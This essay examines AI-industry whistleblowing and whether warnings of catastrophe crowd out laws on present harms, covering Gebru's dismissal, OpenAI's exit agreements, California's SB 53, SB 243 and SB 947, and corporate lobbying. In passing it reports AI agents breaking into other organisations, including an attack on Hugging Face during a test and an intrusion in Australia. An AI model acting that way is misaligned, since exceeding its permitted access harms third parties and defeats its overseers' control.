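In January 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour for reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI teach ChatGPT not to produce such text. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. A month later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In January 2026 people discovered that users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, were turning photographs of women and children into sexualised images and posting them on X.

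The table adds two cases that began with employees: Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, and the agreements that stopped former OpenAI staff from criticising the company.

| Case | Who exposed it | What moved them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's dismissal of Gebru (2020) | Gebru and her colleagues | Anger at censorship of research and at the treatment of Black employees | Nearly 7,000 people signed a petition. Google reorganised the team and fired its other leader. |
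| Pay and conditions of data workers in Kenya (2023) | Workers and a TIME reporter | Low pay, and distress at what they had to read | Workers petitioned Kenya's parliament. |
| OpenAI's exit agreements (2024) | Former employees and a Vox reporter | Distrust of how OpenAI would handle powerful AI, and a wish to speak freely | OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. |
| Meta's chatbot rules on minors (2025) | A Reuters reporter who obtained the document | The motive of whoever supplied it isn't public | Meta removed the passages, and senators called for an investigation. |
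| Anthropic's pirated books (2025) | Three authors who sued | Copyright and payment | Anthropic settled for about $3,000 a book. |
| Sexualised images made with Grok (2026) | People in the photographs, reporters and researchers | Sexual humiliation, and concern for children | xAI restricted the feature, and regulators in several countries opened inquiries. |

These six cases are illustrations, and a different choice of cases would give a different tally. All six became public, so they can't be used to estimate how much misconduct stays hidden. Fear of what AI might become clearly motivated someone in only one of them, the exit agreements.

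Safety researchers were badly placed to discover most of the other cases. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen doesn't give them access to payslips in Nairobi. In the Grok case there was hardly anything to discover, because the images were public on X.

The Anthropic case is a bigger problem for people who expect concern about safety to improve a company's conduct, because it suggests that people who take catastrophe seriously can still behave badly in other ways. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up a company that presents itself as the careful one, but the judge's ruling of June 2025 describes one of them downloading pirated books himself.

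That still does not show that talk of catastrophe kept any of these stories from coming out. Reuters published Meta's rules more than two years after the extinction statement, and the senators responded within days.

### How OpenAI's exit agreements became public

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who had written about catastrophic risks from AI for years, revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who spoke out risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay.

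A secrecy agreement that covers its own existence is hard to expose. An employee who can't mention the agreement can't warn future colleagues about it before they accept a job, and a journalist who hears of it will struggle to find anyone to confirm it. Someone has to give up money or break the agreement before the public can learn that it exists.

When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, after two years as a governance researcher, he refused to sign a contract that would have barred him from criticising the company. He was willing to give up his equity, worth about $2 million according to Time. He said he had gradually lost trust in the ability of OpenAI's leaders to responsibly handle artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can do most things people can. The contract wasn't why he left, but his fear of what OpenAI might build made him want to remain free to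 criticise it.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed. Further leaks made it harder to believe that he hadn't known. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the terms. He may not have read them closely, but a chief executive is responsible for what he signs.

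OpenAI backed down about a week after Vox's first story. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless that promise was mutual. This was a quick and concrete result by the standards of this subject. Two months later, the whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's restrictive agreements.

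By August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on AGI safety remained, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". Staff who leave may criticize the company publicly, but fewer people remain inside to notice new problems, and what former staff can tell outsiders gradually goes out of date.

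### The "Right to Warn" letter and California's law

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to give his name.

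The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about the abilities and weaknesses of their systems but have little duty to tell governments and none to tell anyone else. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help them much, because those laws mainly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks aren't regulated. For example, if a company cut a safety test from a month to a week, an employee who objected might have nothing illegal to report.

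They asked companies for four commitments:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding money people have earned.
2. Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let staff raise concerns in public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

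The fourth is the most demanding. The signatories accept that employees should use an anonymous channel first if their company has one, but say staff should stay free to go to the public until it does. This gives a company that dislikes leaks a reason to create the channel.

These commitments would also help people who are not concerned about extinction. The letter lists the entrenchment of existing inequalities first among its risks, then manipulation and misinformation, and then loss of control. An employee who found that a hiring tool rejected women could rely on the same commitments. It is less clear that low wages at a contractor or the use of pirated books would count as "risk-related", but these are more likely to be illegal already and so to fall under the older laws.

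In 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, a collection of material about the company's governance, its leaders' honesty and its treatment of staff. The Midas Project focuses mainly on the safety of advanced AI and the Tech Oversight Project on the power of large technology companies, so groups with these different concerns can evidently work together. Much of the material had appeared before, so the collection mostly made the existing record easier to use.

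California turned part of the "Right to Warn" argument into law. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the public. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send regular updates to anyone who uses it.

The protection is narrow in three respects:

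- It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or handling the risk of critical safety incidents.
- The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Employees may also report breaches of SB 53 itself.
- They may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with power over the problem, but the law doesn't protect them if they go to a journalist.

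SB 53 would therefore not have protected an employee who gave Reuters the rules on chatbots and children, or one who told Vox about OpenAI's contracts. Critics could reasonably call this an example of the distraction they complain of, since lawmakers concerned about catastrophe wrote a protection that applies mostly to catastrophe. But SB 53 did not reduce protection for other employees, who can still use California's general whistleblower law when they report illegal acts. A broader bill might have been better, but it might not have passed.

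### Resigning in alarm

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than the 2024 letter. His post on X about leaving had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and building machines that they sincerely believed could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said that OpenAI had not grappled with what was at stake for civilisation and that Anthropic was ignoring it.

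Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". An essay in Salon lists employee whistleblowers alongside chief executives and "industry boosters" among those who keep talking up the dangers of AI, and suggests that this is good for business. That suspicion is common, and Coxon's forfeited equity is a good answer to it in his own case, though his warning might still help Anthropic.

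It is less clear that Coxon exposed any misconduct. Axios calls him a whistleblower but describes the post as laying out a broad view that the technology could end humanity, which gives a regulator little to act on. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign led to a document whose terms anyone could read and the company had to defend. Coxon accuses it of general recklessness, which could be the worse offence, but outsiders can't check that without knowing which warnings the company ignored and when.

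Safety concerns can produce both evidence about a company and alarm about a technology, and the alarm reaches more people. If reporters covering a resignation ask only how likely extinction is, they may miss the chance to ask a former insider what he saw at the company.

### Gebru's dismissal and Hinton's remark

Gebru called for whistleblower protection three and a half years before the "Right to Warn" letter. Two weeks after losing her job, she told MIT Technology Review (2020) that researchers inside technology companies need labour protection, whistleblower protection and outside oversight. Without them, she said, ethics researchers risk becoming what her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, called a "fig leaf", covering things up while nothing changes.

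By Timnit Gebru's account, her dispute with Google was about who may suppress research and on what grounds. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Google told her to retract a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers said it overlooked relevant work, although it cited 128 works and she had sent it to many of the people it cited. She didn't know who had raised the objections. She wrote a six-page reply, and a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, answered by asking her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the names of its Google authors.

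Gebru then offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and adopted a more open process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was ready. She seems right to say that Google fired her, because she had offered to leave later, and only if Google refused her terms, but Google cut off her account at once.

By mid-December, more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against her dismissal, along with 4,300 people outside the company. In February, Google reorganised the work so that Kacholia no longer oversaw the team, and a day later Mitchell announced that the company had fired her too (Fortune, 2021). Google accused Mitchell of taking confidential documents. The protest achieved much less than the protests OpenAI faced in 2024, although it was much larger than any of them.

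Geoffrey Hinton was at Google throughout, and left in 2023 to warn about AI. Mitchell said she was upset that he hadn't spoken out during his decade in a position of power there (Fortune, 2023). She objected that he was skipping over existing harms in favour of more distant ones.

Critics often cite what Hinton said about Gebru on television that week, and the transcript from CNN (2023) largely supports their account. Jake Tapper brought up Gebru and asked whether Hinton wished he had supported the whistleblowers more. Hinton answered that "they were rather different concerns from mine" and that it is easier to speak up after leaving. He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

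Taken alone, the comparison is almost true by definition, since a biased language model won't wipe out humanity. It sounds worse as an answer to Tapper's question, which was about supporting colleagues the company had punished. A person can think rogue AI is the greater danger and still defend somebody who lost her job for criticising her employer. Hinton used the size of his own worry to explain why he hadn't done so, which is what critics mean by distraction.

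Meredith Whittaker helped to organise Google employees against a military contract and says the company pushed her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she argued that raising concerns works only if the people who raise them are safe, so respected colleagues who stay silent while a company retaliates are tacitly endorsing the retaliation. She also disputed Hinton's advice about leaving before raising concerns. She said that leaving first may be easier, but employees have more power when they stay and collectively threaten to stop working.

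Her argument about silence is persuasive, and it applies whatever the silent colleague is worried about. But it doesn't show that fear of rogue AI caused Hinton's silence in 2020. He told CNN that he was a scientist who had "suddenly realized" that these systems were getting smarter than people. If that realisation was recent, it can only explain how he later justified his silence, not why he stayed silent more than two years earlier.

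A year after the interview, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter. The signatories acknowledge that they aren't the first to speak about these issues, but don't name Gebru. Hinton had ranked her concerns below his own, yet he ended up supporting protections much like the ones she had asked for. The protections came too late for her, and they got attention only because safety researchers' equity was threatened.

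### Danger as a reason for secrecy

Fear of catastrophe could also help a company hide misconduct. A laboratory that thinks its research could help terrorists has a respectable reason to publish less, and that secrecy may also conceal lawbreaking. Employees who think the world will be safer if their company builds powerful AI first may forgive conduct they would otherwise report.

People at OpenAI have cited safety as a reason for secrecy since its early days. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, wrote to colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, because sharing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during its dispute with Elon Musk. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, the company gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding how it had built the model,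 including what data it had used.

Danger has been a stated reason for withholding details of training data, but this secrecy also obstructs people with ordinary complaints, such as authors who need those details because they suspect that a company has copied their books. It is doubtful that danger was the real reason. A company with competitors and a risk of copyright suits would want to hide its training data anyway, and Meta, whose leaders didn't sign the extinction statement, also stopped describing its data in detail in 2023.

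Elsewhere the secrecy looks commercial. Altman said the provision in the exit agreements should never have existed, and he didn't defend the agreements as protection against dangerous leaks. Bloomberg notes that nondisclosure agreements are standard at many technology companies, and that the link to their shares bothered OpenAI's staff. Google wasn't trying to prevent a catastrophe when it told Gebru to withdraw her paper. No one has shown that danger was the reason OpenAI waited weeks to tell Australia about its agent's intrusion.

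Some secrecy about AI is justified. For example, nobody should publish an unpatched flaw in a hospital's software just to prove that a model found it. In their letter, Hilton and colleagues ask employees to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and they would let companies protect trade secrets. But outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate redaction from one that merely suits the company, so they also ask for an independent organisation that could receive the full story.

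The evidence is mixed on whether fear of catastrophe makes employees loyal to their company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, says he wrote a memo about the company's poor security and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. He says OpenAI reprimanded him for this and later fired him for leaking information that wasn't secret. This is only his account, but if it is accurate, his fear that someone might steal a dangerous technology led him to report a weakness, and the company used confidentiality against him. He had also refused to sign the letter of November 2023 in which almost all of OpenAI's employees demanded that the board resign for firing Altman. Many of those who signed had a large financial stake in Altman's return, so fear of catastrophe isn't needed to explain their loyalty.

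Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic (Salon mistakenly places him at OpenAI), is a better example of how fear and loyalty can go together. He publicly supported Coxon's account of what people at Anthropic believe, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe, and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

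Someone who holds both views has an obvious reason to stay at Anthropic, since he may think a less careful company would take its place. He might also be slow to report a smaller offence that could damage the company. But there is no sign that Hubinger has kept quiet about anything, and his statement is unusually damaging for an employee to make in public.

Nobody seems to have measured whether employees who fear an AI catastrophe are more or less willing than their colleagues to report misconduct. A researcher could ask many employees from both groups what they would do about an underpaid contractor, a pirated dataset and a skipped safety test, then compare their answers. Employees who had signed agreements not to discuss their employer would be the hardest to include.

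## Whether warnings of catastrophe displace rules on present harms

An employee who reports a harmful practice may achieve little if no law forbids it. Critics say that talk of rogue AI helps prevent such laws from passing. They argue that companies gain prestige, investment and political influence by warning of catastrophe, and that lawmakers who listen spend their limited time on distant threats instead of present harms. The claim that companies benefit and the claim that lawmakers are distracted need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other.

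### What companies may gain from warnings

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, try to reconcile people who worry about present harms with those who worry about losing control of AI. They also write that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies. Three of the benefits they list match effects that Swoboda and colleagues examined: the talk attracts investors, lets a small group of executives dominate the debate, and draws attention away from present problems, such as disputes over copyright and surveillance. Bristow and colleagues also argue that the talk makes a product look powerful, helps with recruitment, encourages burdensome rules that protect large companies from competitors, and lets companies appear to ask for regulation while their less powerful products avoid it. They add that media companies benefit too, because frightening stories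 attract readers and people tend to think pessimists are clever.

The paper presents these gains as fact, but much of the support it cites is the opinion of other commentators, such as *Nature*'s editors. A few pages earlier, it more accurately lists whether AI companies benefit from directing attention to existential risk among the questions people disagree on.

The evidence for several of the possible gains to AI companies is weak. The warnings haven't made most Americans trust the companies' leaders, and it's unclear whether they impress investors. Fear of catastrophe probably leads some people to join the laboratories, but it also led Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon to leave. Anthropic's warnings didn't prevent the copyright lawsuit against it over pirated books.

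SB 53, California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk, is evidence against the claim that such rules are designed to protect the leading laboratories from competitors. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small rivals are exempt from them.

The remaining two gains, influence over the discussion and the appearance of wanting regulation, are more plausible. The best way to judge them is to look at which laws passed and what the companies asked for.

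### California's laws and vetoes

California is a good place to test whether warnings of catastrophe displace rules on present harms, because several of the leading AI laboratories are based there and its legislature passes laws on both.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic AI risks, on 29 September 2025. It protects some whistleblowers, creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which addresses present harms from companion chatbots, programs that act as friends or partners. Their operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages,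 so in this respect SB 243 gives victims more than SB 53 does.

Amendments weakened SB 243 before it passed. According to *SB 243*, the California Legislature's official analysis of the final bill, they significantly narrowed its requirements, removed outside audits and delayed its start. Two trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), had opposed the bill. In a statement before a committee hearing, CCIA (2025) argued that it could treat programs for tutoring, mock interviews or customer service as companions. CCIA objected to the bill's scope and cost, and didn't suggest in the statement that legislators should worry about bigger dangers instead.

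The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 in the same month that the legislature finished work on SB 53. The Daily Journal reports that supporters cited the case of a 16-year-old boy from Orange County who killed himself that April and whose parents were suing OpenAI.

A critic could still cite two vetoes that autumn as evidence that warnings of catastrophe displace other rules. On 13 October, about two weeks after approving a law on catastrophe, Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed two stronger bills on present harms. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. SB 7 would have restricted how employers use software to manage workers.

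But legislators had passed the vetoed bills, so a distracted legislature can't explain why they failed. Newsom's stated reasons weren't about catastrophe either. DLA Piper (2025) reports that he thought AB 1064 might amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he called SB 7's restrictions "overly broad" and objected that the bill would require notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also wanted to see first how well the state privacy agency's forthcoming rules worked.

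He had handled catastrophic risk in much the same way a year earlier, when he vetoed SB 1047. On all three subjects, he rejected a strict bill and signed a milder one.

| Subject | Bill that Newsom vetoed | Milder law that he signed |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | SB 1047 (2024) required safety tests before release and made developers answer for harm | SB 53 (2025) requires published safety plans and incident reports |
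| Software that manages workers | SB 7 (2025) covered nearly all employment decisions, for contractors as well as employees | SB 947 (2026) covers the discipline and dismissal of employees |
| Children and chatbots | AB 1064 (2025) kept children away from chatbots that might foreseeably harm them | SB 243 (2025) requires safety procedures and reports |

The governor seems wary of strict rules on an important local industry, whatever the rules are about. He still signed 18 AI bills in September 2024 alone (Jasnow, *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law*). In 2025 the state again passed a significant number of bills on AI harms and chatbots (Mithani, 2025, *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*).

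### Two bills by one senator

In 2026, Senator Jerry McNerney wrote both an auditing bill and a bill on firing by software. The Senate passed the auditing bill, SB 813, by 31 votes to 7 and the employment bill, SB 947, by 29 to 9, and Newsom signed both in September. The passage of both bills suggests that legislators did not have to choose between addressing catastrophe and addressing present harms.

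SB 813 creates a commission to write standards for auditing AI systems, and a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of auditors. The standards are voluntary. *SB 813* (2026), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that a company wouldn't become liable just for failing to meet one. The analysis also notes that California had never required independent audits of AI systems, although several bills had proposed them.

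SB 947, which addresses a present harm, has more force than McNerney's other law. From July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the decision with evidence such as personnel records or interviews. If the person can't corroborate it, the employer can't use the software's output. The employer must also give the employee written notice, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

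His auditing law covers more than catastrophe, though. Auditors can use its standards to check whether a system complies with any applicable state law, which could include laws against discrimination. The bill drew support from groups with quite different concerns, including Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Oakland Privacy and the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants safety testing of advanced systems.

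Senator Jerry McNerney used fear of AI to promote both laws. When Newsom signed SB 813, soon after Coxon's resignation, McNerney said that people had learned "just this week" of real threats to humanity, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. He had promoted SB 947 as protection against "robo bosses" and said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". Someone worried about rogue AI could also have said this, but McNerney was arguing for protecting warehouse workers and office staff.

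Neither bill began as a response to the alarm, since the Senate had passed both before the attack on Hugging Face. Complaints about employers may have mattered more to SB 947. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* suggests that the worker laws were partly a response to Meta employees who said biased AI tools had disproportionately selected people on medical leave for layoffs.

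The opposition to SB 947 shows that resistance to such rules comes from industry groups and local governments. The Assembly committee's *SB 947* (2026) lists dozens of opponents, led by the California Chamber of Commerce and including grocers, hospitals, winegrape growers, apartment owners and the League of California Cities. They complained about compliance costs and lawsuits, and few of them have any reason to talk about superintelligence.

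Uber and Lyft also opposed the bill. The June 2026 version protected independent contractors and covered "deactivation", which means cutting a driver off from an app, but the signed law covers only employees. The companies' dependence on contractors is enough to explain why they would want that change, without any theory about existential risk.

TechNet opposed both of McNerney's bills. It said SB 813 would add to a patchwork of state standards, and it joined a coalition that said SB 947 would raise costs. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear among the registered opponents of SB 947, but that isn't good evidence that they supported it or were neutral, because a company can let a trade association oppose a bill on its behalf.

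### Postponements in Europe and Colorado

The critics' best example comes from Europe. Much of the EU's AI Act concerns high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 or later. The EU did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Those rules, which the EU has been able to enforce since August 2026, require developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

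The EU's rules address present harms as well as catastrophe, though someone looking only at the dates might conclude that it had put catastrophe first. The rules for general-purpose models respond to a present complaint by requiring developers to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. When the EU postponed the high-risk duties, it added a ban on AI-made intimate imagery, in the same year as the scandal over Grok's sexualised images.

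The pressure for delay came mainly from business. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked the EU to delay its AI rules for two years. They said the rules were unclear and overlapping and would make Europe less competitive. They wanted to delay the rules for general-purpose models too, which suggests they weren't using fear of such models to get rid of the other rules. The European Commission's main practical argument for delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply with the rules for high-risk systems weren't ready.

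Opposition to Colorado's 2024 AI act likewise didn't depend on warnings of extinction. The act was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings about its effect on innovation and about a patchwork of state laws, and businesses complained about the cost of complying. The legislature delayed the act in 2025. President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's, on the grounds that a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to produce false results. The legislature later replaced the act.

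Congress has passed no law on catastrophic AI risk, so warnings of catastrophe have hardly displaced any rules on present harms there. It did pass the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The bipartisan AI safety bill that Meghan Houser mentions in The Contrarian has stalled.

This evidence doesn't rule out that lawmakers would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Officials in Brussels might have finished the standards sooner if they had spent less time on general-purpose models. But known opponents with ordinary reasons for objecting to the rules can explain each delay or veto, which leaves little to attribute to distraction.

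### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, though AI companies should have welcomed it if they wanted lawmakers to concentrate on catastrophe. Anthropic asked for changes and eventually said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The Hill reported that several prominent California Democrats in Congress also had concerns.

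The companies were more willing to support milder bills. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic backed SB 53, while OpenAI did not endorse it. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that both companies endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 in 2026, OpenAI only hours before Newsom signed them. A company gives up little by supporting a bill that sets voluntary standards, especially in a week when a former employee is publicly warning about the industry. This fits the claim that companies like to appear to want regulation.

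The claim that AI companies warn of catastrophe to look responsible fits Anthropic less well than OpenAI. In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, and for the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail. He compared this to the regulation of aircraft. Such a rule could cost Anthropic a great deal of money, which is a reason to doubt that he proposed it only to look responsible.

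Amodei's proposal supports a narrower complaint, because its tests leave out discrimination, fraud and harm to children. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If Congress passed this proposal and then considered its work on AI finished, it would be doing what the critics fear. But the proposal doesn't require Congress to stop there, and critics would need evidence that Anthropic has resisted rules on the omitted subjects.

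Campaign spending is also evidence against an industry plan to distract lawmakers with warnings of catastrophe. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law on catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. AI companies and their investors are therefore funding opposing sides, and the larger sum went to the side that opposes a law on catastrophic risks.

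The companies disagree about slowing down, too. OpenAI says it will argue for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Anthropic told Politico that it wants a lawful way for companies to pace their releases of powerful models. These proposals differ because a company that delays a release can keep building and testing the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so slower releases alone wouldn't have prevented the attack. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown, though Meta delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

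Houser suspects that a slowdown might suit some companies because it would give them more time to make profits before selling shares to the public. That is possible for a company that is already ahead. A company trying to catch up would benefit less, which may be one reason the companies can't agree to slow down.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the best evidence that alarm about AI can benefit companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia agreed to take responsibility for the safety of their own AI. They promised internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the promise in court. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) calls the agreement "morally binding". It followed a summer in which the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations, and it leaves the companies largely in charge of policing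 themselves.

Still, Meta took part alongside the companies that warn loudest, and its leaders didn't sign the extinction statement. Trump had also made clear that he didn't want to hold the industry back, so he might well have preferred self-regulation whatever the companies said about extinction.

The accord didn't stop California from acting on present harms. The next day Newsom signed 13 AI-related bills, including SB 947. Others restrict tools that try to read employees' emotions and require more detail in notices of layoffs caused by automation. According to Engadget, Newsom used an expletive to dismiss the idea that the industry could regulate itself. He also compared AI's dangers to those of air travel, much as Amodei had.

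### The risks that companies disclose

Companies also choose which risks to mention in their own documents. In early 2026, Saeri and colleagues collected annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people then checked the results.

The largest companies acknowledged discrimination as a risk more often than misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values. Of the 100 largest, 41% acknowledged discrimination and 2% acknowledged misalignment. Among the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. A company that wanted to use rogue AI as a distraction might be expected to mention it more often than this.

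The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that matter most to the dispute, because they weren't publicly traded. The study also doesn't cover what executives say in interviews or private meetings with ministers. A company has legal reasons to tell its shareholders about discrimination, which could lead to lawsuits, but it may prefer to discuss extinction at public events.

The omissions are more useful to critics of corporate power than to people who call rogue AI a distraction. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI might concentrate power among those who control it, or that competition might lead developers to release unsafe systems. Only three mentioned inequality and unemployment, while 35 mentioned weapons and cyberattacks and 29 mentioned fraud. Saeri and colleagues think companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to other people.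 If so, companies leave out rogue AI and their own power for much the same reason.

Companies can acknowledge a risk without acting to reduce it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure to reduce AI risks but rarely said which risk it was for, and 32 acknowledged no AI risk.

### The risks that researchers overlook

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that safety research has overlooked two present harms: addiction to chatbots and deskilling, where people lose abilities because they leave the work to AI.

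Researchers searched the technical documents of seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, for terms related to various risks. Developers had given attention to discrimination and hate speech from the beginning. They had given more attention to cyberattacks and weapons in the last two years, and very little to deskilling or addiction.

The leading AI conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 of them on safety. Only ten dealt with effects on thinking and mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. They may have missed some because they searched only titles and abstracts, but probably too few to change the overall result.

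This neglect is real, but there is little sign that concern about extinction caused it. The most popular safety subjects were false information and discrimination, both present harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard didn't count research on loss of control, so their figures can't show its share of the field. If that share is large, the subject may still have drawn away researchers who could have studied addiction.

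They suggest other reasons for the neglect, though they admit that these rest heavily on their own impressions. Companies work first on what the law requires and what makes customers comfortable. Academics follow the industry and prefer problems they can publish on quickly. It is also easier to recognise hate speech in a single answer than to notice that someone has become dependent on a chatbot over hundreds of conversations.

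The commercial reason is the most convincing. A chatbot that encourages people to use it less will probably earn its owner less. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, an early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The trade associations opposed the bill, and the signed law contains no such rule.
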